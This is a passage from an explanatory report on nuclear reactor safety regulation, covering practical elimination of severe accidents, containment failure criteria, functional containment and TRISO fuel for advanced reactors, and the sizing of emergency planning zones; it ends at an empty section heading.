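Regulators prefer a demonstration of physical impossibility. WENRA's simplest example is a crane that can lift a load only 5 meters, so it can't drop the load from 10. A more realistic case involves boron, which operators dissolve in the coolant to absorb neutrons. If a large slug of water without boron reached the core, the power could surge. The designer can rule this out by making the tanks of unborated water too small to supply such a slug. This kind of argument can't depend on pumps, valves that must move, or operators, because all of them sometimes fail.

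Few accidents are impossible in this sense. For the others, the designer has to show with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. The main evidence is a set of independent safeguards that can withstand the accident's conditions and won't be disabled by earthquakes, floods or maintenance errors. A PRA can support the case but isn't enough on its own. Under the French and German guidelines that developed from the 1993 objectives, a designer can't demonstrate practical elimination by meeting a general "cut-off" probability.

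WENRA goes further and says that the designer should adopt any additional measure that is reasonably practicable, even if an accident is already very improbable. For some of WENRA's expectations, "reasonably practicable" means that the utility must take the measure unless it can show that the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The filters that the NRC considered for Mark I and II plants might have failed this test too, but because of their cost, not because the calculated risk was already low.

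### How a designer makes the case

The designer begins by listing the accidents that could defeat the containment. The IAEA guide suggests five groups:

- accidents that destroy the core and break the containment almost at once, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel or an uncontrolled power surge;
- core melts that break the containment early, through direct containment heating, a steam explosion or burning hydrogen;
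- core melts that break it late, because molten fuel eats through the floor or nothing removes the heat;
- core melts with a bypass, or with the containment open during a shutdown;
- severe damage to spent fuel in its storage pool.

To avoid missing anything, analysts start with each phenomenon that might break a containment and look for accidents that could produce it. They also go through every sequence that leads to a severe accident and check what it would do to the containment.

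The designer then chooses safeguards for each group, considering both their expected effectiveness and their possible drawbacks, such as operating when they aren't wanted. The last step is to demonstrate that the safeguards are sufficient, using engineering judgment, calculations of how the accident would develop, and a PRA. Experimental data on molten cores are scarce, so analysts vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. The plant's safety report has to record the whole argument.

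### Melt ejection at high pressure

One example is direct containment heating, in which molten fuel sprays out of a vessel that fails at high pressure. Sandia studied whether the containments of existing Westinghouse plants would survive it. The European approach for new reactors is instead to prevent the core from melting at high pressure.

Such an accident typically begins with a small leak, or with steam escaping through a relief valve. The reactor loses its water, but the pressure stays high because the opening is small. Designers therefore add dedicated valves that let the steam out much faster. If operators open them in time, the pressure is very low when the molten fuel gets through the vessel, so the fuel pours out instead of spraying.

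At Flamanville 3 in Normandy, operators have to open these valves themselves. The reactor is an EPR, a large pressurized-water design that French and German companies developed. Automatic valves might open by mistake and drain coolant from a healthy reactor, and a manual system avoids this. But because the valves rely on both moving parts and people, the designer can't claim that a high-pressure melt is impossible. The case for extreme unlikelihood has to cover several points:

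- the valves are large enough to lower the pressure before the vessel fails;
- the rush of steam doesn't itself damage the containment;
- operators get a clear signal to act, have enough time, and can check that the valves have opened;
- maintenance errors or a severe external hazard won't leave the valves unusable;
- the valves' power supply and other support systems are as reliable as the valves have to be.

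Suppose that, without the valves, the core would melt at high pressure once in a million years, and that operators fail to open them in 1 of every 100 such accidents. The valves then reduce the frequency of high-pressure melting to 1 in 100 million per year. But if a tenth of the accidents begin with a power failure that also disables the valves, the frequency is about 11 in 100 million per year. Better valves or training could hardly reduce this, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared power supply. Giving the valves a separate supply would remove that part of the risk, which is why the rules emphasize independence.

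### Containing the other core melts

Lowering the pressure does not stop the core from melting, so the plant still needs a way to handle the molten fuel. The EPR uses a core catcher. The melt first collects in a pit below the vessel, which is lined with concrete designed to melt into it. It then burns through a plug and flows down a channel into a separate chamber with a floor area of about 170 square meters. There it spreads into a shallow layer, which is much easier to cool than a deep pool. Its arrival opens valves that let water flow in by gravity, first beneath the floor and then over the melt.

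The chamber stays dry until the melt arrives, because molten fuel that falls into water can cause a steam explosion. According to the IAEA, avoiding such a fall is the preferred way to eliminate steam explosions that could break the containment. The catcher also keeps the fuel from melting through the building's concrete base, and some catchers reduce the amount of hydrogen produced. In other designs, such as the AP1000, operators flood the space around the vessel to keep the melt inside it.

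Either way, the cooling water turns to steam, and something has to remove the heat from the containment. The IAEA requires the equipment for managing core melts to be as independent as practicable of the systems that prevent them. The EPR's core catcher is only partly independent, because it draws water from the same large tank as the emergency pumps. The tank is inside the containment, however, so water leaking from the reactor drains back into it.

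WENRA has given design goals for what people outside may have to do after a core melt that the plant is built to contain.

| Distance from the reactor | Measures that may be necessary |
|---|---|
| Up to about 3 km | Evacuation, sheltering, iodine tablets |
| About 3 to 5 km | Sheltering, iodine tablets |
| Beyond about 5 km | None of these, and farm produce should generally be fit to eat after the first year |

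Nobody should have to move away permanently, even from the innermost zone. The distances are for judging a design, and authorities usually plan emergency measures for larger zones.

WENRA treats any event that breaks these goals as a failure of the containment function. This adds another definition of failure to those based on leakage, dose and release size. This definition is stricter about late releases than a CCFP that covers only the first 24 hours.

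The goals also require that a vent for core melt accidents have a filter and not be the main means of removing heat, and they say it should not be necessary early in the accident. GE's vent for the ABWR had no separate filter, so GE would have had to argue that the water pool served as one.

### How this differs from a CCFP limit

Under practical elimination, the regulator judges bypass separately from the accidents that pumps prevent, so better pumps do not cause a reactor to fail the requirement, as they can with the one-in-ten test.

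Design B would not pass despite its very low CDF, because its containment always fails. The IAEA guide says that a low probability of core damage "is not a reason for discounting" ways to protect the containment. The designer has to assume that the core melts and provide for it. This is close to the structuralist view of defense in depth.

But "extremely unlikely" still describes a frequency, and the rules don't define it with a number. In October 2008, WENRA's members asked the association to consider quantitative goals. It decided against them because it thought they would be no more informative than the qualitative objectives and would require standardized calculation methods, and because meeting a number might not be enough. These reasons are sensible, but each regulator must still decide whether, for example, one bypass in two million years is rare enough.

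Even when a regulator judges each accident sequence separately, a numerical limit can still apply to their total frequency. The IAEA guide says that if a plant has a target for early or large releases, all the eliminated sequences together must stay within it. Ten sequences with a frequency of 2 in 10 million per year each might look acceptable one at a time, but together they would cause 2 large releases in a million years, which is twice the NRC's old guideline.

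### When the label replaces a safeguard

A designer who has practically eliminated an accident does not have to design for its consequences. This gives designers an incentive to label accidents "practically eliminated" when they would be expensive to contain. IRSN warns against using the label merely because the designer has provided no way to limit an accident's consequences. The IAEA says that practical elimination is not an alternative to mitigation and does not remove the need for emergency planning.

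Spent fuel pools show how hard this is to follow. In France the pools are outside the containment, so melting fuel there could cause a large release. IRSN acknowledges that limiting such a release is technically possible, and some reactors elsewhere have their pools inside the containment. French authorities accepted the outside location because these accidents develop slowly and workers have time to add water. They then required practical elimination because there was no containment to rely on. This may well be a reasonable choice, but the lack of mitigation resulted from a design decision, not a technical limit.

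IRSN also says that any agreement to treat an accident as practically eliminated reflects the knowledge and technology of its time. Regulators may reopen the question, for example at a plant's periodic safety review. By then it may be too expensive to add a core catcher or move a pool, so a mistake at the design stage can be hard to correct.

Countries disagree about which accidents should be labelled "practically eliminated". WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs* reports that all its members apply the label to accidents in which the containment fails early, but only some apply it to late failures. IRSN opposes including late failures. When pressure builds slowly, operators have time to act and analysts are less uncertain about what will happen, so IRSN thinks the designer should provide ways to limit the release. Countries that include late failures can reply that these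 also contaminate land and ought to be extremely unlikely. The same containment cooling system might satisfy both approaches, but a French designer couldn't omit it by arguing that the accident was too rare.

### Countries that set two numbers

Some regulators have also kept numerical targets. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, compared the goals of six countries. South Korea limits CDF and large early releases. Canada and Finland limit CDF and releases of more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137. Japan has goals for CDF and for the frequency of containment failure, which its Nuclear Safety Commission proposed in 2006.

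| | CDF target, per reactor per year | Second target, per reactor per year | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 in 10,000 | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | Containment failure: 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Canada, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | Large release: 1 in a million | 0.1 |
| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | Large release: 5 in 10 million | 0.05 |

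The ratio between the targets is one in ten in three of the four countries, although the countries' targets measure different things. Only Japan's pair of targets corresponds directly to CCFP. In 2013, Japan's new regulator added a target of 1 in a million per year for releases above 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, which is a hundredth of the CDF target.

The cesium limit protects land, which the NRC's health objectives do not cover. Kim and Kim tested the limit with a model of a 1,400-megawatt reactor in average, dry weather. After a release containing 100 terabecquerels of cesium, the dose from contaminated ground over four days was mostly below 10 millisieverts, the level at which US guidance recommends sheltering or evacuation. With ten times as much cesium, several areas exceeded that level. But a four-day dose is weak evidence of whether people could live there for the next 30 years,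 and rain would have deposited more of the material nearby.

Regulators' targets also differ widely in how rare a large release must be. If the bypass in the two-sequence reactor released more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, its frequency of 5 in 10 million per year would be within Canada's target. It would equal Finland's target, leaving no room for other such releases, and would be five times Sweden's target of 1 in 10 million per year.

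These pairs, like the CDF and LERF objectives that the NRC considered in 2000, do not enforce the ratio between their two numbers. Design B, with a CDF and an LRF of 1 in a million per year, would meet the South Korean and Canadian pairs and Japan's 2006 goals. It would miss Finland's release target, but halving its CDF would be enough to meet it.

A country that relied on these numbers alone could therefore approve a reactor with no effective containment. The IAEA's requirement to design for a core melt prevents this for water-cooled reactors. According to the IAEA's guide, some of its recommendations may not suit reactors that use other coolants or more innovative designs.

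## Can a reactor do without a containment building?

Under current US policy, a reactor can do without a containment building if the designer shows that other barriers will keep releases low enough. Several companies want to build such reactors, cooled by helium, liquid sodium or molten salt instead of water. Some would rely on the fuel itself to hold most of the radioactive material. CCFP is hard to apply to many of these reactors because they have no event that clearly corresponds to core damage.

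### When core damage has no counterpart

In a water-cooled reactor, core damage is a fairly distinct event, because fuel that loses its water usually overheats and bursts its cladding within hours. A core of coated-particle fuel has no obvious point at which it becomes damaged, because the particles fail one at a time. Each particle is a grain of uranium fuel, less than a millimeter across, sealed in ceramic coatings, and the core of a small power reactor may hold a few billion of them. A few are defective from the start, and more fail as the temperature rises.

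Some molten salt reactors have their fuel dissolved in the coolant. The fuel is liquid in normal operation, so melting can't be an accident, and there is no cladding to fail. Xenon and krypton bubble out of the salt all the time, and a separate system collects them. A leak from that system could release radioactive gas even if the salt in the reactor was undisturbed.

NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Approach*, part of a 2018 staff paper, replaces core damage with a broader event, the "unplanned migration of fission products", which could be anything from a slight leak to the loss of most of the core's cesium. To calculate a CCFP, an analyst would have to choose how much migration counts as the event, and that choice can determine the result.

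Suppose a helium-cooled reactor with coated-particle fuel has three possible accidents, and its containment counts as failed if someone at the site boundary would receive more than 25 rem.

| | Events per million years | Share of particles that fail | Dose at the site boundary, rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overheating | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Water leaks into the core | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
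| A large pipe breaks and air enters | 1 | 1 in 50 | 50 |

Changing the definition of core damage changes the CCFP without making the reactor any more or less safe. If any additional particle failure counts as core damage, the CCFP is 1 in 1,011, or about 0.001. If at least 1 particle in 10,000 has to fail, it is 1 in 11, or about 0.09, which just meets the one-in-ten guideline. If the threshold is 1 in 100, only the last accident counts and the CCFP is 1.

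The NRC's commissioners had already allowed for different targets for different classes of reactor in June 1990, and Chilk gave "confinement instead of containment" as an example of what might justify a different target. A confinement is a building that holds back some radioactive material but is neither leak-tight nor able to withstand high pressure. But the NRC still assumed that every reactor could have core damage. The standard the commissioners approved for advanced reactors in 1993 included a version of the 24-hour goal, measured from the onset of core damage.

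### From a building to a set of barriers

Water-cooled reactors need a strong building partly because their coolant is hot and under pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam. NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* traces the main US containment types to this kind of accident. Sodium and molten salt coolants work at close to atmospheric pressure, so a leak does not put the same load on the building.

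There is an argument for letting the pressurized helium out of the building after a pipe breaks. As long as the fuel is intact, the helium carries little radioactive material, and the fuel heats up slowly after the break, often over a day or more. If the building has already vented the helium and closed again, little pressure remains to push out whatever the fuel releases later. The Fort St. Vrain reactor in Colorado, which ran from 1979 to 1989, had this kind of pressure-venting containment.

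The NRC took a long time to turn this idea into a policy. In 2003 its staff asked the commissioners to agree that a building could be acceptable without retaining pressure if it met performance requirements. The commissioners refused because they had too little information, and told the staff to develop those requirements first. The staff began work on a rule, postponed it in 2007 and dropped it in 2016. Interested parties could not agree on a name for the structure, because words like "containment" and "confinement" each suggested a particular type of reactor.

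The staff returned with a method in September 2018. NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018) uses the term "functional containment" for one or more barriers that, together, keep releases of radioactive material small. The staff avoided the word "confinement" because people might take it to mean something weaker than a normal containment. The ACRS supported the method but cautioned that setting criteria for individual components would not be easy. The commissioners approved the method in December 2018.

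Under this method, the NRC sets dose limits for the plant, and the designer works out how well each barrier has to perform to meet them. The building counts as part of the functional containment only for accidents in which the designer needs it to hold back radioactive material. It may still have to protect the reactor from floods and aircraft crashes, support the cooling system or delay intruders.

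The staff's main argument for flexibility resembles EPRI's objection to CCFP. A developer might spend money on fuel testing, another cooling system or a pressure-retaining building. If the NRC required the building in every case, the developer would have less reason to improve the fuel. This is a fair point about incentives, but with flexibility the containment can also become weaker as claims about the fuel become stronger. The NRC wanted a containment target in 1990 because it did not fully trust such claims.

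The decision also went further than the staff's April 2018 guidance, which gave three versions of the design criterion for containment. Only the version for gas-cooled reactors accepted a functional containment. The version for sodium-cooled reactors called for a low-leakage, pressure-retaining structure, and the general version called for an essentially leak-tight barrier. The decision, made later that year, allowed the functional approach for all reactors that don't use water as a coolant.

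### How a coated particle works

The best evidence for a functional containment comes from TRISO fuel, the most common type of coated particle. The name is short for "tristructural isotropic". From the inside out, a particle consists of:

- a kernel of uranium oxide, or of uranium oxide mixed with uranium carbide, which retains many of the fission products;
- a porous carbon buffer, which leaves room for gas and for the kernel to swell;
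- a layer of dense carbon, which holds gases and protects the kernel during manufacture;
- a layer of silicon carbide, which gives the particle most of its strength and is the main barrier to metals such as cesium;
- an outer layer of dense carbon, which protects the silicon carbide and can hold gases if it cracks.

Manufacturers press thousands of particles into a graphite pebble or cylinder.

The US Department of Energy began its main series of qualification tests in 2006. In the first, AGR-1, Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 particles for roughly three years, until nearly 20 percent of the uranium atoms in some of them had split. No particle had all its coatings fail, which gives 95 percent confidence that the rate of such failures under those conditions was below about 1 in 100,000. In a few particles the silicon carbide failed while an outer or inner carbon layer held,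 which lets cesium escape but retains most of the gas.

The laboratory then heated samples of the irradiated fuel in furnaces for about 300 hours at 1,600 to 1,800°C. Designers of small gas-cooled reactors generally try to keep the fuel below about 1,600°C in an accident. Complete failures were very rare at 1,600°C, though more of the silicon carbide layers failed at 1,800°C. Even intact particles leak some radioactive silver, which can pass through silicon carbide.

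Suppose a small reactor's core contains 20,000 terabecquerels of cesium-137. If 1 particle in 100,000 failed and lost all its cesium, the fuel would release 0.2 terabecquerels. About 1 particle in 200, or 500 times as many, would have to fail for the release to reach the Finnish and Canadian threshold of 100 terabecquerels if nothing else held the cesium back.

Other barriers reduce the release further. Graphite around the fuel particles absorbs some of the metals. In a gas-cooled reactor, the pressure vessel and pipes hold the helium, and radioactive dust settles on their surfaces. In a salt-cooled reactor, the salt dissolves much of the cesium and iodine that leave the fuel. Even a building that isn't leak-tight can slow the remaining gas and give airborne particles time to settle.

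### Calculating a release from the physics

To give credit for these barriers, the analyst needs a mechanistic source term, an estimate of the release based on the physics of specific accidents. The older US practice for water-cooled reactors assumed a standard release into the containment: all the noble gases, half the iodine and 1 percent of the solid fission products. The designer then had to show that the containment would keep the dose outside within limits. The assumed release depends little on fuel quality, so this approach would give a coated particle almost no credit.

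A mechanistic calculation follows each radioactive substance from the fuel to the environment. In its simplest form:

release = amount in the core × fraction leaving the fuel × fraction leaving the coolant system × fraction leaving the building

After a water leak in the hypothetical reactor, the fractions for cesium might be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. The release would be 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 terabecquerel. A real calculation follows each step over time and treats iodine, cesium, strontium and the noble gases separately, because they behave differently.

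An analyst can't estimate the fractions independently. Steam from a water leak may react with exposed fuel and graphite, wash old deposits off the pipes and push open a relief valve. If the steam raised the second fraction from 0.1 to 1, the release would be 10 terabecquerels. The analyst therefore has to calculate each fraction for the conditions of that accident.

The commissioners approved mechanistic source terms for advanced reactors in 1993, on three conditions that the staff still applied in 2018. Designers must have enough understanding of the reactor and fuel, and enough test data, to be confident in the calculation. They must be able to model how fission products move through every barrier and pathway. The set of accidents they analyze must cover severe accidents and the uncertainties of the design.

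For coated particles, this evidence includes irradiation tests, furnace tests and measurements of how fission products move through graphite. The silicon carbide data don't apply to fuel dissolved in salt, so the designer of a reactor that uses it needs to know how much cesium and iodine the salt retains, what evaporates at high temperature, and what happens if the salt spills and comes into contact with air or water.

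### Frequency against dose

NEI 18-04, an industry guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, explains how to use these calculations in a license application. The NRC endorsed it in 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233. The designer lists accident sequences, groups similar ones together, and estimates the frequency of each group and the dose at the site boundary over 30 days. The more often a group occurs, the lower its dose should be. On the guide's chart, the target line passes through these points:

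| Frequency, per plant per year | Dose at the site boundary, rem |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 |
| 5 in 10 million | 750 |

The slow overheating in the example happens once in 1,000 years, so the dose limit on the line is about 5 rem. The limit is about 110 rem for the water leak and 480 rem for the air accident. All three accidents are well below the line, and the analyst did not have to decide which of them counted as core damage. The frequencies are for the whole plant, so an event that damages several reactors appears as one accident with a larger dose.

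Designers also analyze a set of design-basis accidents in which only safety-related equipment works, and the dose in these must stay within the NRC's limit of 25 rem. Under NEI 18-04, they compare the plant's total risk with the NRC's health objectives as well, so that a design can't pass by having many small risks that add up to a large one, though White explains that meeting these objectives is not a regulatory requirement.

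The frequency-dose chart cannot replace CCFP for balancing prevention and mitigation. Design B would be within the target line if its once-in-a-million-years accident gave a dose below about 480 rem at the boundary. A dose that high could kill many of the people who received it. On the chart, a rare accident with a high dose and a more frequent one with a low dose can both be acceptable, regardless of how many barriers to a release the design has.

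NEI 18-04 therefore adds a separate review of defense in depth. Reviewers consider whether the plant has enough layers of defense, whether it depends entirely on one feature or program, and how uncertain the calculations are. In the air accident, the broken pipe has already opened the coolant boundary, and the building may have vented. Reviewers could ask for a way to reclose the vent or limit how much air reaches the core, even though the dose is only about a tenth of what the line allows. But the review has no equivalent of the 0.1 figure, so two reviewers could disagree about the same reactor, as they could under the "reasonable balance" test for operating plants.

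### What Part 53 requires

The NRC has since written Part 53 of its regulations, a complete set of rules for reactors of any type. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's list of recent rules. Applicants may use either Part 53 or the older rules.

*Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (eCFR, 2026) sets a firm limit of 25 rem for design-basis accidents. For other accidents, applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. The rule doesn't name the metrics or give any numbers for them. Its design requirements don't include a containment building.

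The NRC staff's draft would have made the numerical health objectives a requirement for the first time. The commissioners rejected this, and Commissioner Wright proposed letting applicants justify their own measures, which might be the health objectives, CDF, LRF, LERF or something new. This avoids requiring a core damage measure for a reactor where the concept makes no sense. But it also lets an applicant choose a measure that suits the design, so two reactors may have no reported figure in common to compare.

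The rule is more definite about barriers, defining defense in depth as "two or more independent and redundant layers" and prohibiting the safety analysis from relying exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or program. Designers must also qualify their computer codes, including those that calculate source terms, for the conditions in which they use them.

How well this guards against relying on one barrier will depend on what counts as one feature. A designer might count the several coatings on a TRISO particle as separate layers, but they come from the same factory, reach the same temperature and surround the same kernel, so it is hard to call them independent. The word "engineered" may also let designers rely on a natural property, such as a core's tendency to produce less power as it heats up. The NRC had asked the public how to treat such properties. NRC (2026) lists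 152 submissions on the proposed rule, including those from Kairos Power and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### The first reviews

In December 2023, Kairos became the first of the new developers to get a construction permit for a reactor with a functional containment. Its Hermes test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, will produce 35 megawatts of heat and use TRISO pebbles and a molten fluoride salt coolant. Like the owners of many research reactors, Kairos calculated the dose from one deliberately pessimistic "maximum hypothetical accident" instead of using the NEI 18-04 method.

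Hermes is a relatively easy case because the reactor is small and its coolant is at low pressure. The salt also retains radioactive material by dissolving it, whereas the fuel particles seal it in silicon carbide, so a bad batch of particles wouldn't make the salt less effective. In 2024 the NRC also issued a permit to Abilene Christian University in Texas for a small research reactor with fuel dissolved in salt. White notes that both projects needed exemptions from existing rules.

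The case for omitting a containment building is harder to make for commercial reactors. X-energy and the chemical company Dow applied in March 2025 to build four helium-cooled reactors with TRISO pebbles in Seadrift, Texas. These reactors have no salt to absorb radioactive material that escapes the fuel, so the case depends more on the fuel particles preventing its escape.

TerraPower's Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, would use metal fuel rods and liquid sodium coolant. Core damage still has a fairly clear meaning for this reactor, because the rods can melt, so an analyst could calculate something like a CCFP. TerraPower nevertheless proposed a functional containment, in which the cladding, the sodium, the reactor vessel and other enclosures together limit the release of radioactive material. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025 and found no safety reason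 to refuse a construction permit.

Lyman objected that the staff had put off a final judgment on the functional containment until TerraPower applied to operate the plant. By then, he argued, it would be utterly impractical to add a physical containment. US rules allow the NRC to issue a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and the company takes the risk that the NRC will later refuse to let the plant operate. But the NRC might find it hard to reject a nearly finished plant for lacking a building that it could have required at the start.

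### Prevention and mitigation in one component

A more basic objection is that a TRISO particle's coatings are meant both to protect the fuel from damage and to contain the radioactive material, so if they fail, both functions fail together. In a water-cooled reactor, the cladding and the containment are separate and have different weaknesses. The NRC's staff accepted this dual role for the coatings in gas-cooled reactors in 2014, when they agreed that the main standard should be to keep the particles intact, rather than to allow many failures and rely extensively on the vessel and building.

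The whole plant therefore depends on fuel quality. Suppose a factory error leaves a twentieth of the core's particles with weak coatings, and a fifth of those fail in an accident. One percent of all the particles would then fail, and the hypothetical reactor's fuel would release up to 200 terabecquerels of cesium-137, twice the Finnish and Canadian threshold. The AGR-1 result of no failures in 300,000 particles would not have revealed this error, because that result applies only to fuel made and used in the same way as the fuel tested.

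Lyman has argued for years that coated particles don't justify leaving out a leak-tight containment. One of his concerns is how the fuel behaves outside test conditions. Most of the furnace tests used helium, whereas some of the worst accidents let in air or water. Many particles also failed unexpectedly during irradiation in one of the five capsules of AGR-5/6/7, a later test in the same series. Investigators suspected that nickel from the temperature sensors had attacked the silicon carbide. If so, the cause lay in the test equipment and wouldn't occur in a reactor without such sensors next to the fuel, but the test still showed that one unexpected contaminant can damage many particles at once.

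Supporters point out that manufacturers can test samples from every batch of fuel by burning off the outer carbon and measuring how much uranium dissolves in acid, which reveals defective silicon carbide. Operators can also measure the radioactivity in the coolant every day and shut down if too many particles are leaking. A conventional containment gets a leak test only every few years, and nobody can test it with a molten core. However, some fuel defects appear only at accident temperatures, so coolant measurements in normal operation might not reveal them.

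The particles also avoid some of the common causes of failure in ordinary containments. They hold radioactive material without electricity, valves or operators, so a flood like the one at Fukushima would not disable them directly, provided the reactor can lose its heat without pumps. They also don't all fail at once when the temperature passes some limit, whereas a containment that bursts can release a large amount of radioactive material suddenly.

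These replies are a good argument that a small reactor with well-tested particles could be safer than many existing plants, but a less convincing one for having no effective second barrier. A regulator could test for such a barrier by assuming that a fixed share of the particles fail for an unknown reason, then working out what the other barriers would do. This test doesn't require a definition of core damage. If 1 percent of the particles failed in the hypothetical reactor, the salt, vessel or building would have to hold back at least half of the cesium to keep the release below 100 terabecquerels.

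In 2005 the NRC's staff preferred a similar standard. They would have added selected credible accidents with potentially large releases to the design basis, and the containment would have had to meet its dose limits even in those accidents. Under the 2018 method, the designer's analysis and the defense-in-depth review instead determine how much fuel failure to allow.

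## Does a low accident frequency justify a smaller emergency planning zone?

Emergency planning is the last layer of mitigation. If the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment all fail, people nearby can still avoid much of the dose by leaving or staying indoors, provided there is a plan to warn and move them. Since 1980, US rules have required such plans within about ten miles of every large reactor, however low its core damage frequency. Since 2023, a small reactor, or one that doesn't use water as a coolant, can have a planning zone that ends at the site boundary. A low accident frequency can help justify this, because analysts may leave the rarest accidents out of the calculation that sets the zone's size.

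### Where ten miles came from

In December 1978 a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published NUREG-0396, which recommended two emergency planning zones around each plant. Within about 10 miles, officials would prepare to evacuate or shelter people before a radioactive plume reached them. Within about 50 miles, they would prepare to keep contaminated food and water from consumers. The NRC required both zones in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident.

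Thompson (1997), in *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors*, reviewed the task force's reasoning for the NRC's commissioners. The task force based the zones on the consequences of a wide range of accidents, "tempered by probability considerations". It compared these consequences with the EPA's protective action guides, the doses at which officials should act to protect people. The main guide is 1 rem to the whole body, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The task force rejected risk, probability and cost-effectiveness as bases for the zones, partly because it was hard to say what level of each would be acceptable.

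The inner zone had to satisfy three criteria:

- It should include the areas where design-basis accidents, the ones a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, could exceed the guides.
- It should include the areas where the less severe core melts could exceed them. In these, the molten fuel goes down through the base of the building and does not release its radioactive material straight into the air.
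- It should be large enough for planning to substantially reduce severe early health effects in the worst core melts.

For the worst core melts, the task force used accidents from the *Reactor Safety Study* to calculate the probability that a person at each distance would receive more than 200 rem, a dose that can cause serious illness or death within weeks. This probability fell sharply at about 10 miles. Like CCFP, it is conditional on an accident having happened, so a plant whose core melts one-tenth as often has the same probability at each distance if the mix of accidents is the same.

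The zone didn't depend on any one plant's accident frequency, and the task force called planning "a matter of prudence rather than necessity". The zone also didn't cover every accident. If a release threatened people farther away, officials would extend the response beyond 10 miles, using the staff and equipment they had already prepared. In a 1987 decision on the Shoreham plant in New York, the commissioners acknowledged that nobody had calculated the safety margin of the 10-mile radius "in any precise fashion".

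Two plant owners requested smaller zones based on their own risk studies. In 1985 the owner of Calvert Cliffs in Maryland asked for a 2-mile zone, and a year later the applicants for Seabrook in New Hampshire asked for a 1-mile zone. The NRC's staff said they couldn't consider the Calvert Cliffs request while they were still studying severe accidents, and a licensing board found the Seabrook analysis incomplete. Neither response settled whether a low calculated risk could ever justify a smaller zone. The commissioners also turned down three petitions to enlarge the zones or set them site by site.

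### Better containments in the 1990s

The industry's next attempt concerned new designs. In July 1993 the commissioners thought it was too early to decide on emergency planning for advanced reactors, but they asked their staff for criteria that could justify simpler requirements. EPRI proposed criteria that December. The main one was the dose limit of 1 rem at half a mile over about 24 hours, which EPRI expected the AP600 and GE's Simplified Boiling Water Reactor to meet comfortably.

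EPRI supported this with two frequency limits, 1 in 100,000 per year for core damage and 1 in a million per year for accidents that gave a dose above 1 rem at half a mile. For a reactor at the first limit to meet the second, at most one in ten core damage accidents could exceed that dose. EPRI had opposed a CCFP criterion, but its planning goals contained much the same ratio.

EPRI also wanted designers to meet the NRC's health objective for prompt deaths without assuming that anyone evacuated in the first 24 hours. This was a sensible precaution. Many risk estimates are low partly because analysts assume that people will evacuate, so it would be circular for an owner to use such an estimate to argue against evacuation plans.

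The dose test was less convincing. As Thompson described it, the calculation assumed that radioactive material escaped into an intact containment, but emergency plans matter most when the containment fails. Combustion Engineering made the same kind of calculation when it found that the dose at System 80+'s site boundary was below the EPA guides. EPRI had a separate criterion to show that the containment would stay intact.

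NRC staff tested the new water-cooled designs against the 1978 criteria. In design-basis accidents, no dose exceeded the guides beyond about 2 miles, so that criterion alone would have allowed a much smaller zone. For core melts, Brookhaven National Laboratory found that doses fell off with distance much as they had in the 1978 study. The earliest releases began about an hour and a half after operators would recognize a severe accident, compared with half an hour in the 1978 study. The staff thought this gain was too small to justify relaxing the rules on warning the public. They recommended no change because the new designs made severe accidents rarer but did not make their potential consequences much smaller.

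According to Thompson, the result might be different if the NRC ignored some accidents as too improbable. The agency would first have to decide how improbable an accident must be to ignore, and whether extra safety in one layer of defense could justify less in another. Federal, state and local emergency agencies would also have to accept the change. The Nuclear Energy Institute said in November 1996 that it might petition for such a change, but it hadn't by January 1997, and the NRC staff stopped work on the subject.

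### The 2023 rule

Small reactors revived this question. The NRC's commissioners approved a rulemaking in 2015, and the agency published a draft rule in 2020. The draft drew 2,212 comment submissions, most of them form letters. According to World Nuclear News' *US regulator OKs SMR emergency preparedness rule*, all four commissioners voted for the final version. It took effect in December 2023 as section 50.160 of the NRC's regulations, with related changes elsewhere.

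NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the notice that introduced the rule, explains that it is an optional alternative to the old requirements. It is open to water-cooled reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts of heat per module, to reactors with other coolants, and to new research reactors and medical isotope plants. The inner planning zone is the area that meets two conditions:

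- Someone there could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release begins, "considering accident likelihood and source term, timing of the accident sequence, and meteorology".
- People there need protective measures that officials have planned in advance and can carry out promptly.

The 96 hours begin with the release, so a dose that arrives two days into a slow accident still counts, whereas it might not have under EPRI's 24-hour test. The second condition can make the zone smaller. The NRC reasons that if a release starts several hours after the accident begins, officials may have time to decide what to do without a ready-made plan. Such an accident might give people outside the fence more than 1 rem without bringing their homes into the zone.

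If the zone doesn't extend past the site boundary, the owner doesn't need an off-site radiological emergency plan. The owner still has to hold drills, consider hazards from neighboring facilities, and describe how authorities would keep contaminated food and water from consumers, a requirement that replaces the fixed 50-mile zone.

The draft had told applicants to analyze a "spectrum of credible accidents". Several commenters asked what "credible" meant, and the NRC deleted the phrase. It said it would determine which accidents were credible when it reviewed the plant's safety analysis, and it added likelihood to the factors to consider. This kept a second definition out of the emergency planning rules. But the notice gives no frequency below which an applicant may ignore an accident, so the decision that Thompson described in 1997 must now be made for each application.

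### Moving the boundary by dropping an accident

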